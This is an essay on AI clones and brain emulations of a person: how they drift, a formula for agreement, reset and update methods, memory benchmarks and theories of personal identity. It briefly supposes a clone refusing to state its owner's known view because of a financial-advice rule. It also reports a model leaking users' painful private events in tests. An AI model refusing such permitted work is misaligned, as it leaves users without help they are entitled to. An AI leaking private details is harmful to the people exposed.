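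A clone could fail in the same way. If Ruth's clone uses a saved routine to send her monthly gift to the parish, a change to her bank's payment system might stop the gift, and someone looking at her account could think she had lost her faith. A new rule against financial advice could be just as misleading, because the clone might decline to say whether Ruth would take the loan even though the interview in its prompt makes her opinion of debt clear.

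Qian and colleagues examined 15 public tests of AI agents and found none that applied the same change to agents with different users' histories and measured how the failures spread. One measure they propose is the share of previously successful tasks that an agent fails after a change. Someone maintaining a clone of Ruth could measure this by asking it, after every update, the questions she answered when she was 40. That would catch many changes in the clone, but it wouldn't show whether Ruth herself had changed.

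### Adding up the errors

A copy may have been wrong at the start, the original may have changed, and the copy may have changed too. For yes-or-no questions, a simple formula combines all three. Let a be the probability that the copy's first answer matches the past person's. Let s be the probability that the original gives the same answer now as then, and c the probability that the copy does. If the three are independent, the probability that copy and original agree today is

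(1 + (2a − 1)(2s − 1)(2c − 1)) / 2

Suppose a clone of Ruth matched her on 80% of questions when she was 40. Since then, she has kept 90% of her answers and the clone has kept 95% of its own. Out of 1,000 questions, the clone was right at first and neither has changed on 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 1,000, or 684. The clone may also have been wrong at first, Ruth may have changed her answer, or the clone may have changed its own. If exactly two of these happened, they still agree, because each question has only two possible answers and the second change reverses the effect of the first. For example, the clone may have wrongly said at the start that Ruth would skip a parish meeting, and Ruth has since stopped going. This adds 32 questions, so they agree on 716 in all, or about 72%.

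| Case | a | s | c | Agreement today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clone in the example | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 72% |
| The same clone, if its answers never changed | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 74% |
| The clone in the example, after the same period again at the same rates | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.905 | 66% |
| An exact copy that never changes | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 90% |
| An exact emulation that changes as often as Ruth | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 82% |

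In this example, the clone's initial errors lower its agreement with Ruth more than its later drift does. Stopping the drift would raise agreement by only about two percentage points, while making the clone perfect at the start would raise it from 72% to 86%. Oddly, the exact copy that never changes agrees with Ruth more often in the table than the emulation does, because the emulation's changes are unrelated to hers.

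The formula assumes the same probabilities for every question, but the questions that are hardest for a clone to predict may also be the ones on which people change most. Suppose that half the questions are easy, with a at 0.95 and s at 1, and half are hard, with a at 0.65 and s at 0.80. The averages are still 0.80 and 0.90. With c at 0.95 throughout, the clone agrees with Ruth on about 90% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones, so for anyone who consults it mainly about hard decisions, it is little better than tossing a coin.

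Replacing the model breaks the assumptions in another way. In the earlier example, the new model changed 32% of the old one's answers, so *c* would be 0.68 and the formula would give 61% agreement with Ruth at 40. The actual agreement is 80%, because the new model works from the same interview and corrects as many errors as it introduces. After a replacement, it is better to measure *a* again and treat the updated copy as a new one.

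Questions with many possible answers need a different formula, because two changes rarely cancel out. If a clone is wrong about Ruth's favourite charity and she then chooses a new one, her new choice will rarely match the clone's answer.

The most serious problem is that the same news can change both minds. Suppose that Ruth and an exact emulation of her each change their answers to 10 questions out of 100. If their changes are independent, on average they both change their answer to one question and each changes nine others alone, so they disagree on 18. If five of the changes are the same for both, they disagree on 10. If all ten are the same, they still agree on every question, although each has changed 10 answers.

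Shared news can even correct an error the copy began with. If Ruth wants to borrow for the holiday flat and her copy would refuse, both may refuse once they read the loan agreement. The formula doesn't allow for this because it assumes that each changes independently of what the other thinks.

A frozen clone will miss most such news. A replacement model's training data may cover a public event, such as a banking crisis, but it won't include the illness of Ruth's brother. Even when the clone gets the news, it may react as most people would rather than as Ruth would. An emulation could react more like her if it heard the same things, but news about the law on emulations might frighten it even if she was indifferent. So the formula is safest for changes that the two make for separate reasons. For other changes, someone would have to find out what each had heard and how each had reacted.

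## Can updating or resetting keep the copy in step?

Resetting a copy to an earlier saved state undoes what has happened to it since, which keeps it faithful to the person as they used to be. Updating gives the copy new information about the original, so that it follows the person as they are now.

### Going back to a saved state

A computer could save the complete state of a brain emulation and later run it again from that point. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman describes how a group of emulations copied from one person could use this. They could pick a version whose skills and loyalty they had tested, run copies of it for a limited time, and then replace those copies with new ones from the same saved state, so that no copy would run long enough to develop different values.

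Shulman is interested in keeping copies loyal to their group, but resets would also keep Ruth's emulation faithful to Ruth at 40. They would be less effective at keeping it faithful to Ruth at 50. In the earlier example, Ruth and an exact emulation that changed as often as she did agreed on 82% of questions. Resetting the emulation before every consultation would raise this to 90%. Resetting could not raise it further, because the remaining disagreement comes from changes in Ruth.

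The reset schedule would have to follow the emulation's own time. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed and reset to its saved state every Monday would live through 19 years between resets.

A reset also erases whatever the copy has learned. If the emulation reads the loan agreement on Friday, spots the clause that triples the interest rate, and is then reset before Monday, it will know nothing about the contract. Someone could leave it a note, but notes that changed its mind would bring back some of the drift the resets were meant to prevent.

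Resetting an AI clone is much easier. Starting a new conversation is a small reset that restores the character the clone gradually loses in long chats. A full reset requires the original records and the original model, which a company may have retired, so a builder who wants that option should use a downloadable model and keep a copy. A full reset is useful to a historian who wants to know what Ruth believed at 40, but not to her accountant, who needs to know what she wants now.

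### Continuous correction in "Learning to Be Me"

Greg Egan's short story "Learning to Be Me" (1990) imagines perfect updating. Everyone in the story has a small computer, called the jewel, in their head from infancy. The jewel receives the same sensory signals as the brain, and a device called the teacher compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's. Whenever they differ, the teacher adjusts the jewel until they match. After years, most people have an operation in which the jewel takes control of the body and surgeons remove the brain.

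The narrator puts off the operation for a long time. Then he finds his body moving and speaking without him, and realizes that he is the jewel. His teacher has failed, and without its corrections his thoughts have begun to differ from the brain's. The brain doesn't notice and goes ahead with the operation, which gives the jewel control of the body.

While the teacher keeps correcting the jewel, nobody can tell whether the jewel would think like the brain without those corrections. An AI clone that receives Ruth's answers every month has the same problem. It may match her well in June because it just received her May answers. A fair test would ask the clone to predict her June answers before it receives them.

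Correction will also stop when the original dies, falls ill or cancels the subscription. An emulation then diverges freely, as the jewel did, while an AI clone stays as it was at its last update. The clone may give no sign that it is out of date, so its builder should make it display the date of that update.

Egan's teacher can read thoughts, but the builder of an AI clone has only what the person says, writes and does. The clone must infer from this what has changed, and most experiments on updating test how well language models do that.

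### Telling a clone what has happened

The easiest update is to tell the clone the date and what is going on in the world. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tried this with clones of people who had answered repeated surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic. They varied the prompts by adding dates, descriptions of the pandemic and current events. Some prompts contained past dates or events the researchers had made up.

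The version of the prompt made little difference to accuracy. In the tenth round of the survey, Gemma 4's accuracy stayed between 78.4% and 78.8%, and the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus varied by at most half a percentage point. A fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, did somewhat worse when the prompt gave a past date or described invented events. Results were similar across all the rounds.

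The models usually recognised the dates and events, so they hadn't overlooked them. People's answers may have depended little on the month, leaving little to gain. Or clones may need personal news, such as whether someone has lost her job.

### Whether life events change personas as they change people

In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to personal news when playing invented people. They used 100 such people, each with a gender, a home region and a short character description. A model took a 44-question personality test as one of these people, read that a major life event such as a divorce or a promotion had happened to that person, wrote a reflection in character, and took the test again. The researchers did this with 11 models and 11 events.

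The researchers had used studies of real people to list 27 pairings of an event with a trait that usually rises or falls after it. The personas moved in the expected direction on a median of 14 of the 27 across the models, about what chance would produce. They also changed just as often on traits for which the research gives no clear direction.

The models failed most clearly on retirement. People tend to become less conscientious after they retire, but every model raised its retired personas' conscientiousness more often than it lowered it. In the median model, conscientiousness rose in 64% of the personas and fell in 7%. If Ruth retired and somebody told her clone, the clone would probably change in the wrong direction.

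The researchers also report that only 11 to 16% of the changes were of a realistic size, but this test is too strict, and most real people would probably fail it too. Their realistic range, 0.035 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, comes from average changes in groups of people. One person's score on a trait moves in steps of 0.1 or more, so a change falls within the range only if the person's answers shift by exactly one point in total.

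Eight models also made choices in ten everyday scenarios before and after each event. Changes in a persona's trait scores were only weakly correlated with changes in its choices (between 0.003 and 0.105). A clone might therefore describe itself as changed but keep making the same choices.

*Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (Vaid and Whillans, 2026) examines day-to-day changes using PsyDyBench, a test that follows 300 invented employees over six working days. One model wrote a daily narrative for each employee, and 34 models then read the narratives and rated how engaged, creative, trusting and psychologically safe each employee felt at the end of the day.

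In 72.6% of the relationships tested, the ratings moved in the direction that research on real workers would predict. But the correlations between the day's circumstances and the ratings were only about 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in people. Circumstances therefore accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in the ratings (the square of the correlation), compared with 4% to 49% in people.

The narratives may be part of the problem. All the models received the same ones, and if these described a hard day too mildly, no model could have responded strongly to it. Vaid and Whillans found that new instructions and repeated ratings didn't strengthen the effect, which fits this explanation. Even so, a clone that updates itself from someone's messages would have the same problem, because the messages would also understate some of what happened.

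Waiting for larger models may not help. The models in PsyDyBench ranged from 1 billion to 671 billion parameters, and the larger ones were no better at getting the direction right. A mid-sized model, Gemma 2 27B, came closest to matching how much people vary from day to day. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters scored about as well as GPT-4.1 mini and better than the much newer DeepSeek V4 Pro. But tests on invented people can only show whether a model follows general patterns of change. To find out whether it can follow a particular person, researchers need records of real people over many years.

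### How LifeMem follows people through a survey

*Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests LifeMem, a system that updates a simulated person after each round of a survey. The test used fifteen rounds of Understanding Society, a long-running British survey that returns to the same people every year. The researchers chose 100 people who had taken part in every round and withheld the answers that LifeMem would have to predict.

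LifeMem begins with a short demographic profile. After each round, it turns the person's answers about their life into separate statements, such as that they have moved house or changed jobs. It stores each statement with the round number and a list of numbers that represents the statement's meaning. It keeps old statements when it adds new ones.

For each question, the program scores every stored event:

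score = similarity × exp(−0.105 × rounds since the event)

Similarity is how close the event is in meaning to the question. The second factor lowers the score by about 10% for every round that has passed, which favors recent events, but an old one can still be selected if it is relevant enough. The five highest-scoring events go into the prompt.

Suppose someone asks whether Ruth would leave the piano to her brother. Their quarrel over the watch, ten rounds ago, has a similarity of 0.8 to the question, which the discount reduces to 0.28. Last Sunday's lunch has a similarity of only 0.4 but is not discounted, so it ranks higher. This ranking is right if Ruth has forgiven her brother, but it is risky if she has only forgotten the quarrel.

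The discount happens to be about as strong as the survey evidence suggests it should be. If two events two years apart are equally relevant, the newer one gets 55% of their combined score. Kiley and Vaisey found that for most questions, the more recent of two answers should get between 50% and 60% of the weight in predicting a third. The two calculations aren't equivalent, because LifeMem ranks events rather than averaging them, but a much steeper discount would be hard to defend.

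Finally, each simulated person has an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained while the main model stays the same. The adapters are identical at first and have no effect until they are trained. After each round, LifeMem trains each person's adapter on their new events, along with a few old ones to limit catastrophic forgetting. The adapter then influences every answer, even when the search finds nothing useful. With Llama 3.1, each update took less than three seconds.

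The researchers compared LifeMem with several simpler methods, including a prompt that contained only the demographic profile. Lower numbers in this table mean a closer match to the real participants, and the two kinds of mismatch have different scales.

| Model | Mismatch in answers: profile only | Mismatch in answers: LifeMem | Mismatch in changes: profile only | Mismatch in changes: LifeMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
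| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.15 | 3.45 | 0.389 | 0.333 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 6.83 | 1.97 | 0.361 | 0.340 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 5.32 | 2.69 | 0.347 | 0.306 |

LifeMem reduced the mismatch in answers by about half or more, but the mismatch in changes by only 6 to 14%. For Ministral, the smaller reduction could be due to chance. The history didn't have to be well chosen to help. Adding random events to Qwen's prompt lowered its mismatch in answers to 3.78 and achieved more than half of LifeMem's improvement.

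Neither measure shows whether the system was right about any particular person. The measure of change compares how often people in the sample moved from one answer to another with how often the simulated people did. Suppose ten of the 100 people stopped going to church and ten others started. If the system picked the wrong ten people for each change, it would still get a perfect score.

The researchers write that their agents "are not digital replicas" and shouldn't be used for important decisions about individuals. They found that the adapters grew steadily more different from one another over the fifteen rounds, but this doesn't show that each one grew closer to its own person. Since the three models are nearly the same size, we can't tell from the results whether a larger model would forecast the panel better.

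### Preferences people have given up

An updated copy also has to stop using old information. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI systems fail to do this. They made 200 simulated users from pooled, anonymised records of 30 days of real social media activity, and added invented messages, chats and calendars. Some test questions came after a short-lived interest, such as planning a cruise or shipping a car, had ended.

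The best system, GPT-5.5 with a written summary that it revised as new activity came in, still relied on the expired interest in 25.7% of cases. The weakest, at 51.4%, was the same model with Mem0, a commercial product that stores short facts and retrieves those most similar to the question. A stored fact about a cruise is as similar to a question about holidays after the cruise as before it, so a search by similarity keeps retrieving it.

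Someone who finishes planning a cruise hasn't changed their values, though, and a system could be good at dropping finished errands but bad at noticing a loss of faith. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested more lasting changes with six months of generated conversations for each of 360 simulated users. In one example, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the change in preference. Later, the model has to choose the reply that would suit her best from five, one of which suits her old preference.

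When the 25 models in the main test made mistakes, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average. Every model chose it more often than the 25% expected if its mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong replies. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly.

Those scores exaggerate how much difficulty changing preferences cause. The researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the history, so the whole test was hard. On average, the models were only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on preferences that had changed than on those that hadn't, so most of the mistakes had some other cause.

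In a smaller experiment on 200 of the questions, Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations. Neither did better than with the full history. But adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. This shows that the models could use a change when the user stated it, but often didn't infer it from the event.

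A better search wouldn't solve this. One standard method, which looks for matching words, found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, while picking the same number of passages at random would have found it for 22.1%. The conversation about the new job doesn't mention how the woman likes to receive advice. Similarly, Ruth's message telling a friend that she has left the church probably doesn't mention the hospice or the holiday flat.

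Memory systems also help some models and hurt others. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents errands such as food orders and travel bookings for 56 invented users whose preferences change over time. When the agents worked from their own notes instead of the full history, GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate rose from 14.0% to 23.1%, while that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of the models without step-by-step reasoning, fell from 45.6% to 42.7%.

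A clone that assumed every event changed the person's mind would also do badly. To make their simulated users realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences that a planned experience might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. Two or more of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale after only 17.5% of the experiences, and some of those moves must be ordinary inconsistency. A clone that kept the old preferences would therefore have been roughly right in more than four cases out of five.

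The dependable way to update a clone is to have the original say what has changed and to record the statement with its date. When Ruth leaves the church, one sentence from her about what she now wants done with her money will help the clone more than a year of her messages.

### Mistaking a mood for a change of mind

Frequent updates can make a clone worse. Suppose Ruth changes her views at a steady rate and keeps 90% of them over ten years, so about 1.1% change each year. Suppose also that she reports her views correctly nine times out of ten, and that her clone has them all right at the start of the year.

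At the end of the year, the builder asks her 1,000 yes-or-no questions. She has changed her mind on 11 of them and reports about 10 of those changes, but she also misreports about 99 of the 989 views that haven't changed. Her answers therefore differ from the clone's on about 109 questions, though she has changed her mind on only 10 of them. If the builder replaces the clone's answer with hers each time, the clone will be wrong about 100 questions, compared with 11 if the builder had left it alone.

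Asking again helps a lot. If the builder changes an answer only after Ruth has contradicted it three times in a row, about nine answers change, eight of them correctly, and the clone ends up wrong about only four questions. This assumes that her errors are independent, which they won't be if she gives all three answers in the same bad week, so the builder should spread the three askings over several months. The drawback is that the clone will be slow to reflect real changes in Ruth.

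Jiang and colleagues used a similar rule to build their simulated users. A preference gained one point for each deliberate action that supported it, such as saving a post, and half a point for each passive one, such as watching a video to the end. It counted as lasting once it had 20 points from deliberate actions or 50 from passive ones, while a passing interest needed only three points. They chose these thresholds by trial and error. A builder would have to set different ones for a subject such as religion, which people may take seriously but rarely mention.

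### Surveillance and the loss of a second opinion

The evidence for updating a copy could come from records like those behind PersonaMem-v3, which contain more than 4,000 actions per user in 30 days. About 95% of these are things people did without meaning to express a preference, such as scrolling past a post. A language model used traces like these to infer "hidden personas", including private hobbies, worries about money or health, and unmet needs. A clone that followed Ruth this closely might notice that she was losing her faith before she had told her family, or even admitted it to herself.

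The copy might also reveal private information to other people. In one test, the system had to answer a question without mentioning a painful event in the user's life, such as a miscarriage or a divorce. Gemini 3.5 Flash leaked private information in 36.6% of cases with the full history in its prompt, compared with 6.5% when it had only a written summary. GPT-5.5 showed no such improvement with a summary, so a builder would have to test each combination of model and memory.

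The surveillance also covers people who never agreed to have a clone. Ruth's messages include those her brother sent her, such as his account of his debts. If she knows that everything she writes goes to her clone, she may also start to write with the clone in mind, which would make her messages a worse guide to what she thinks.

A copy that always follows its original also can't offer a second opinion. The frozen clone at least refuses the loan for the holiday flat, while a perfectly updated one would agree to it because Ruth does. Her accountant would then hear both of them approve the loan, but the clone would only be repeating Ruth's view.

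An easy solution for AI clones is to keep the old versions. LifeMem's store of events already keeps old records alongside new ones, but each year's training changes the same adapter parameters, so the builder would have to save a copy of the adapter every year. The accountant could then ask the versions from 40, 45 and 50 about the loan. If they all agreed, it would probably be safe to go ahead. If they disagreed, Ruth would at least know that either she had changed her mind about it or the clones were unreliable on it.

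An emulation makes the choice harder. The obvious way to update it is to scan Ruth again and run the new scan in its place, which amounts to resetting it to a later saved state. It would lose everything it had learned since the first scan. If it had read the loan agreement and she hadn't, updating it to match her would leave it unable to give her the warning she needed.

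## After they diverge, is the copy still the same person, with the same interests?

Suppose again that the firm scanned Ruth's brain at 40, and that ten years later it wants to replace her emulation with a new scan. This is maintenance if the emulation is only a record of Ruth, but if it is a person, the replacement ends a life that somebody has been living for ten years, and it matters whose life that is. The emulation remembers growing up as Ruth and would probably claim to be her, as would the woman who walked out of the scanner.

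### One person before the scan and two after it

Strict identity is transitive. In an example from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984), if Bertie was the philosopher Russell, and Russell was the author of *Why I Am Not a Christian*, then Bertie was its author. Likewise, if Ruth at 50 and the emulation are both the same person as the woman in the scanner, then they are the same person as each other. But Ruth may be asleep while the emulation is reading, and the two may disagree about God, so they can't both be that woman.

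The easiest claim to drop is that the emulation is Ruth, because she kept her body and the emulation never had one. *Personal Identity* (Parfit, 1971) describes a case, devised by the philosopher David Wiggins, in which having the original body can't settle which person is the original. Surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both of the people who wake up have the man's character and seem to remember his life.

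People have survived the loss of half their brain, so the man would survive if the surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other. That makes it hard to claim that he dies when both halves are successfully transplanted. As Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" The man also can't be just one of the two resulting people, because the halves are exactly alike and nothing could make him the left one rather than the right.

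The original person might instead be both of them, as one person with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit doesn't think this is absurd. He imagines disconnecting the two halves of his brain during a maths exam, trying a different method with each, and then reconnecting them to write out the better answer. He would still be one person, because the halves share a body and soon reunite. But after Wiggins's operation, the two people could live at opposite ends of the earth and fail to recognise each other if they met, so Parfit concludes that they are different people.

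A person and their copy can count as two individuals before they have diverged. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, imagine a world in which people reproduce by splitting in two. They would treat the results as distinct individuals from the moment of the split, because different experiences will shape them. The same seems right for Ruth and her emulation, even though in the first second they would have given the same answer to every question.

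### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit's own solution is to stop asking which of the two is the original. He argues that the man's relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, and that we would call it identity if there were only one of them. He compares regarding the division as death to refusing a drug that doubles your remaining years because you think it will kill you. The only difference is that after the division the extra years run at the same time as the others.

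Parfit argues that psychological connectedness and continuity are what matter. A direct connection holds when someone remembers an earlier experience, carries out an earlier intention, or still has an earlier belief, desire or trait. Connectedness consists of these direct connections and comes in degrees. It is strong if a person has at least half as many connections over a day as nearly all actual people have over a day. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness.

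Ruth at 50 remembers very few particular days from the year she turned 40 and has dropped many of the plans she had then, so she is no longer strongly connected to the woman who was scanned. But she is strongly connected to herself yesterday, as she was yesterday to herself the day before, and about 3,650 of these daily links connect her to the woman who was scanned. The emulation has its own chain of links back to the same woman.

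The emulation could even be more closely connected to the woman at 40 than Ruth is. Suppose we could list 1,000 memories, beliefs and plans that the woman had at 40, and that Ruth has kept 400 of them and the emulation 550, including her faith. By that count, the emulation would be the better source on what the woman was like at 40. The numbers are only illustrative, because Parfit gives no rule for weighing a memory of a wedding against an opinion about debt.

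There are no direct connections between Ruth and the emulation. The emulation doesn't remember Ruth's Sunday lunches with her brother, and Ruth can't carry out a plan that the emulation made last week. They aren't connected through the scan either, because Parfit requires a chain of connections to run in one direction in time, and this one would run back from Ruth to the scan and then forward to the emulation. Parfit (1993) repeats the point in a reply to the philosopher Brueckner, saying that each branch is continuous with the original but not with the other branch. Ruth and the emulation may both still hate debt, but this is only a similarity, since Ruth wouldn't change her mind if the emulation changed its own.

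So on Parfit's view, divergence doesn't affect identity, but it steadily reduces what matters. The same is true within one life. Parfit (1971), in *On "The importance of self-identity"*, suggests that people may be justified in caring less about themselves at another time if the connections are weak. Ruth at 40 could then reasonably care less about the emulation's tenth year than its first, just as she might care less about herself at 90 than at 41.

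Parfit (1973) argues in *Later selves and moral principles* that weaker connections might also loosen old commitments. Suppose Ruth, at 40, promised her parish a tenth of her income for 15 years. At 50 she could say that an earlier self made the promise. The emulation would still like to keep the promise but has no income. The parish would be right to keep asking Ruth for the money, because promises would be of little use if people could escape them by changing their minds.

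Merging the two again, if that were possible, would end the divergence, but the result might represent neither of them. Parfit imagines that he hates red hair and always votes Labour, and that he fuses with someone who loves red hair and always votes Conservative. The resulting person is indifferent to red hair and has no settled party. Merging Ruth, who has left the church, with her devout emulation might similarly produce someone who attends at Christmas without a clear reason for going.

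### The traveller who survives beside his replica

Parfit's best-known case resembles Ruth's more closely, because the original keeps his body. A machine on Earth scans and destroys a traveller's brain and body, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica out of new matter. The traveller has made the trip many times. One day a new scanner leaves him alive on Earth but damages his heart, and he learns that he will die within days. He talks to his replica on a two-way screen. The replica promises to look after his wife and children and to finish the book he is writing.

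The replica is plainly a different person, because if the traveller pinches himself, the replica feels nothing. Parfit nevertheless argues that the traveller's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, because the replica has nearly all the psychological connections that matter. *You Survive Teletransportation* defends a similar view of the ordinary trip, in which the machine destroys the original.

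In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) admits that he would find this hard to believe in the traveller's place. Most of us feel that survival involves a deep further fact, beyond the connections, which is missing in the replica's case. Parfit thinks there is no such fact in ordinary survival either, so he also concludes that ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated.

Even if Parfit is right, the consolation depends on how recent the copy is. The traveller's replica lacks only his last few days, which is no worse than forgetting a weekend. If Ruth were dying at 50, an emulation made when she was 40 would lack her loss of faith and every lunch with her brother, and would have ten years of someone else's memories instead. By Parfit's standard, it would continue the 40-year-old Ruth quite well but preserve little of what she had become since.

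### Other theories of who survives

The philosopher David Lewis tried to keep the common-sense idea that identity is what matters. *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (Lewis 1983) describes a person as a series of brief stages linked by mental continuity and connectedness. Two people can share stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On this view, two people lay in the scanner, sharing one body and one set of thoughts. *Survival and Identity*, a set of course notes on Lewis's theory, explains that we can still count only one woman at that time if we treat people who share a stage at a given time as identical at that time.

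On this theory, there were two people all along, so divergence can't turn one person into two. But how many people there were at the start depends on what happened later. If the firm had cancelled the scan, there would only ever have been one Ruth.

Parfit objected that if one of the two dies soon after the split, the other's survival doesn't help her. Lewis replied that before the split neither can wish for her own survival alone, because a single shared stage does the thinking for both. They can only wish "let us survive", which may mean that at least one of them survives or that both do. He illustrated the weaker wish with a kind of insurance from a novel by Justin Leiber. A company records your mind from time to time and, if you have a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis said that if this would more or less satisfy you, you mainly want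 at least one of you to survive.

That reply works only before the split. At 50, Ruth thinks separately from the emulation and can wish that she herself will survive. The emulation's survival doesn't fulfil this wish. The insurance might therefore satisfy the woman who bought it at 40 but disappoint Ruth on her deathbed.

Robert Nozick (1981), in *Philosophical Explanations*, proposes that a later person is you if they continue you closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. Ruth kept her body as well as her mind, so she continues the original Ruth more closely than the emulation does, at least at first. If she had died in the scanner, the emulation might have been her. Later divergence could also matter. If Ruth lost her memories and character, she might no longer be the closer of the two, depending on how much the body counts. The obvious objection is that the emulation's identity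 shouldn't depend on whether somebody else is still alive. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare states the principle as "More you-ish stuff around can't take you from survival to non-survival." Nozick rejects that principle, and many people find this the hardest part of his theory to accept.

Michael Cerullo (2015), in *Uploading and Branching Identity*, argues that identity can branch, so that if a scan leaves the original brain intact, the person's consciousness continues in both the brain and the upload. Ruth and the emulation would then be different selves, but both would remain continuations of the woman at 40, however far they diverged. This view requires giving up the rule that made Bertie the author of Russell's book. It is also hard to say what the woman in the scanner should expect to see next, since nobody will see both the clinic and the simulated room.

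Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the method of copying makes no difference to whether the person survives. Many people think they would survive if tiny artificial neurons gradually replaced their own, but would die if a machine scanned and destroyed their brain and built a replica elsewhere. Wiley and Koene imagine an operation that replaces all the neurons in place at once. This differs from scanning and copying only in distance, and even gradual replacement puts each artificial neuron 10 to 100 microns from the cell it replaces. It differs from gradual replacement only in speed, and a gradual operation lasting 100 days would still have to replace 10,000 neurons a second. They see no reason why a person should survive up to some particular distance or speed and die beyond it, so they conclude that either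 all these operations preserve the person or none does.

The argument gives little weight to history, which some people think is essential. Parfit describes a wooden ship that stays in the harbour for fifty years while its owners gradually replace every plank. It is still the same ship, but an exact replica would not be. Wiley and Koene also set aside cases in which the original survives, so their argument doesn't settle Ruth's case. But they distinguish identity, which may fade by degrees, from survival, which doesn't. A man of 80 may have nothing left of the mind he had as a child, yet the child didn't die. If Ruth survived as the emulation, ten years of change wouldn't undo her survival.

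Eric Olson argues in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each of us is a living animal, which continues as long as its life does, whatever happens to its memories. On this view, the emulation was never Ruth, even in its first second, because a computer program isn't an animal. Their later divergence is irrelevant to whether it is her. An example from Bernard Williams, which Parfit retells, gives this view some support. A surgeon will cause you pain while he replaces your memories with Napoleon's. Most people would still dread all of the pain, as if they expected to be there for the whole of it.

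Parfit replies by imagining a series of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of your cells, until the person who wakes up is an exact replica of Greta Garbo. If there must always be a yes-or-no answer to whether you survive, then some tiny change along the way determines whether you live or die. He finds it more plausible that the question has no answer in the middle of the series. He compares this to a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with the same name and rules. Unless the club had a rule about re-forming, there may be no fact about whether it is the same club. But two clubs that meet at the same time are clearly two clubs, however similar they are.

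### Digital doppelgängers as a way of extending a person

AI clones fit these theories much less well than emulations do, but some bioethicists think they might extend a person in a weaker sense. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* (2024), published in the February 2025 issue of the *American Journal of Bioethics*, compares clones with medical attempts to extend human life beyond about 120 years. It suggests that a model fine-tuned on someone's data could offer "person extension" without biological continuity. According to the article, a doppelgänger may not literally continue the person on the dominant philosophical accounts, but it might still achieve some of what people want from a longer life. The article also considers accounts on which being a person depends partly on one's relationships, and suggests that a doppelgänger could preserve some of the benefits of those relationships.

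Annoni and colleagues think it almost certain that language models have no experiences. If they are right, Ruth's clone could run for a century without giving her any more experiences.

Memory is another difficulty. Parfit imagines that a fellow climber shouts just before Parfit falls and is knocked out, and later tells him what the shout was. Years later, Parfit seems to remember hearing it. But this isn't a memory, because it comes from what the other climber told him and not from the experience. Everything an AI clone seems to remember comes from a record in much the same way. Parfit thinks an unusual cause might be just as good as the normal one, as an artificial eye might be as good as a natural one. That helps the case for an emulation, which would copy the traces that Ruth's experiences left in her brain, but not for a clone.

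The argument from relationships is more promising, but it weakens over time. After Ruth's death, her brother might find it comforting to talk to her clone on Sundays. Friends change each other, though, and a frozen clone would stay the same while he grew older. If the clone instead learned from their talks, it would gradually become a companion shaped by what he said, and the comfort it gave him would have less and less to do with Ruth.

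A clone could more plausibly help the original with things she had started, such as a half-written parish history. She might well value this help without thinking it made her live longer.

### Why shared values don't give shared wishes

Philosophers who disagree about the woman in the scanner can still agree that Ruth at 50 and her emulation are two individuals. Being two individuals is enough for their interests to conflict, even on the first day, when their minds are exactly alike.

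In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, John Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that someone was making a mess, but he stopped to fix his own bag only when he thought "I am making a mess." Thoughts about oneself affect what people do in a way that a description of the same facts may not.

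Wishes work the same way. Lewis analyses wanting as a relation between a subject and a property the subject wants to have. When Ruth wants to keep her house, she wants to have the property of owning it. The emulation wakes up wanting to have the same property. It might plan to rent out the house and use the income to pay for its computer. Ruth and the emulation have the same wish in Lewis's sense, which puts them in conflict because there is only one house.

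If a person and her exact copy both want the parish to repair its roof, one repaired roof satisfies them both, and either can work for it on the other's behalf. They will tend to be allies in a cause like this, but rivals for a job that only one of them can have. The rivalry needn't come from any difference in values. Both may care about having a secure home and useful work, and both may think that a person should keep what she has earned.

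In Parfit's story, the traveller's replica loves the traveller's wife and expects to live with her. The two men don't quarrel over this because the traveller is dying of heart failure. If he were healthy, both men would remember marrying her and want to go home to her, and she would have her own view about which of them was her husband.

Divergence can make this kind of conflict less severe. After ten years, the emulation may have its own friends and work among other emulations, and no longer care about a house it can't walk around in. The two would then get on better because they would less often want the same things.

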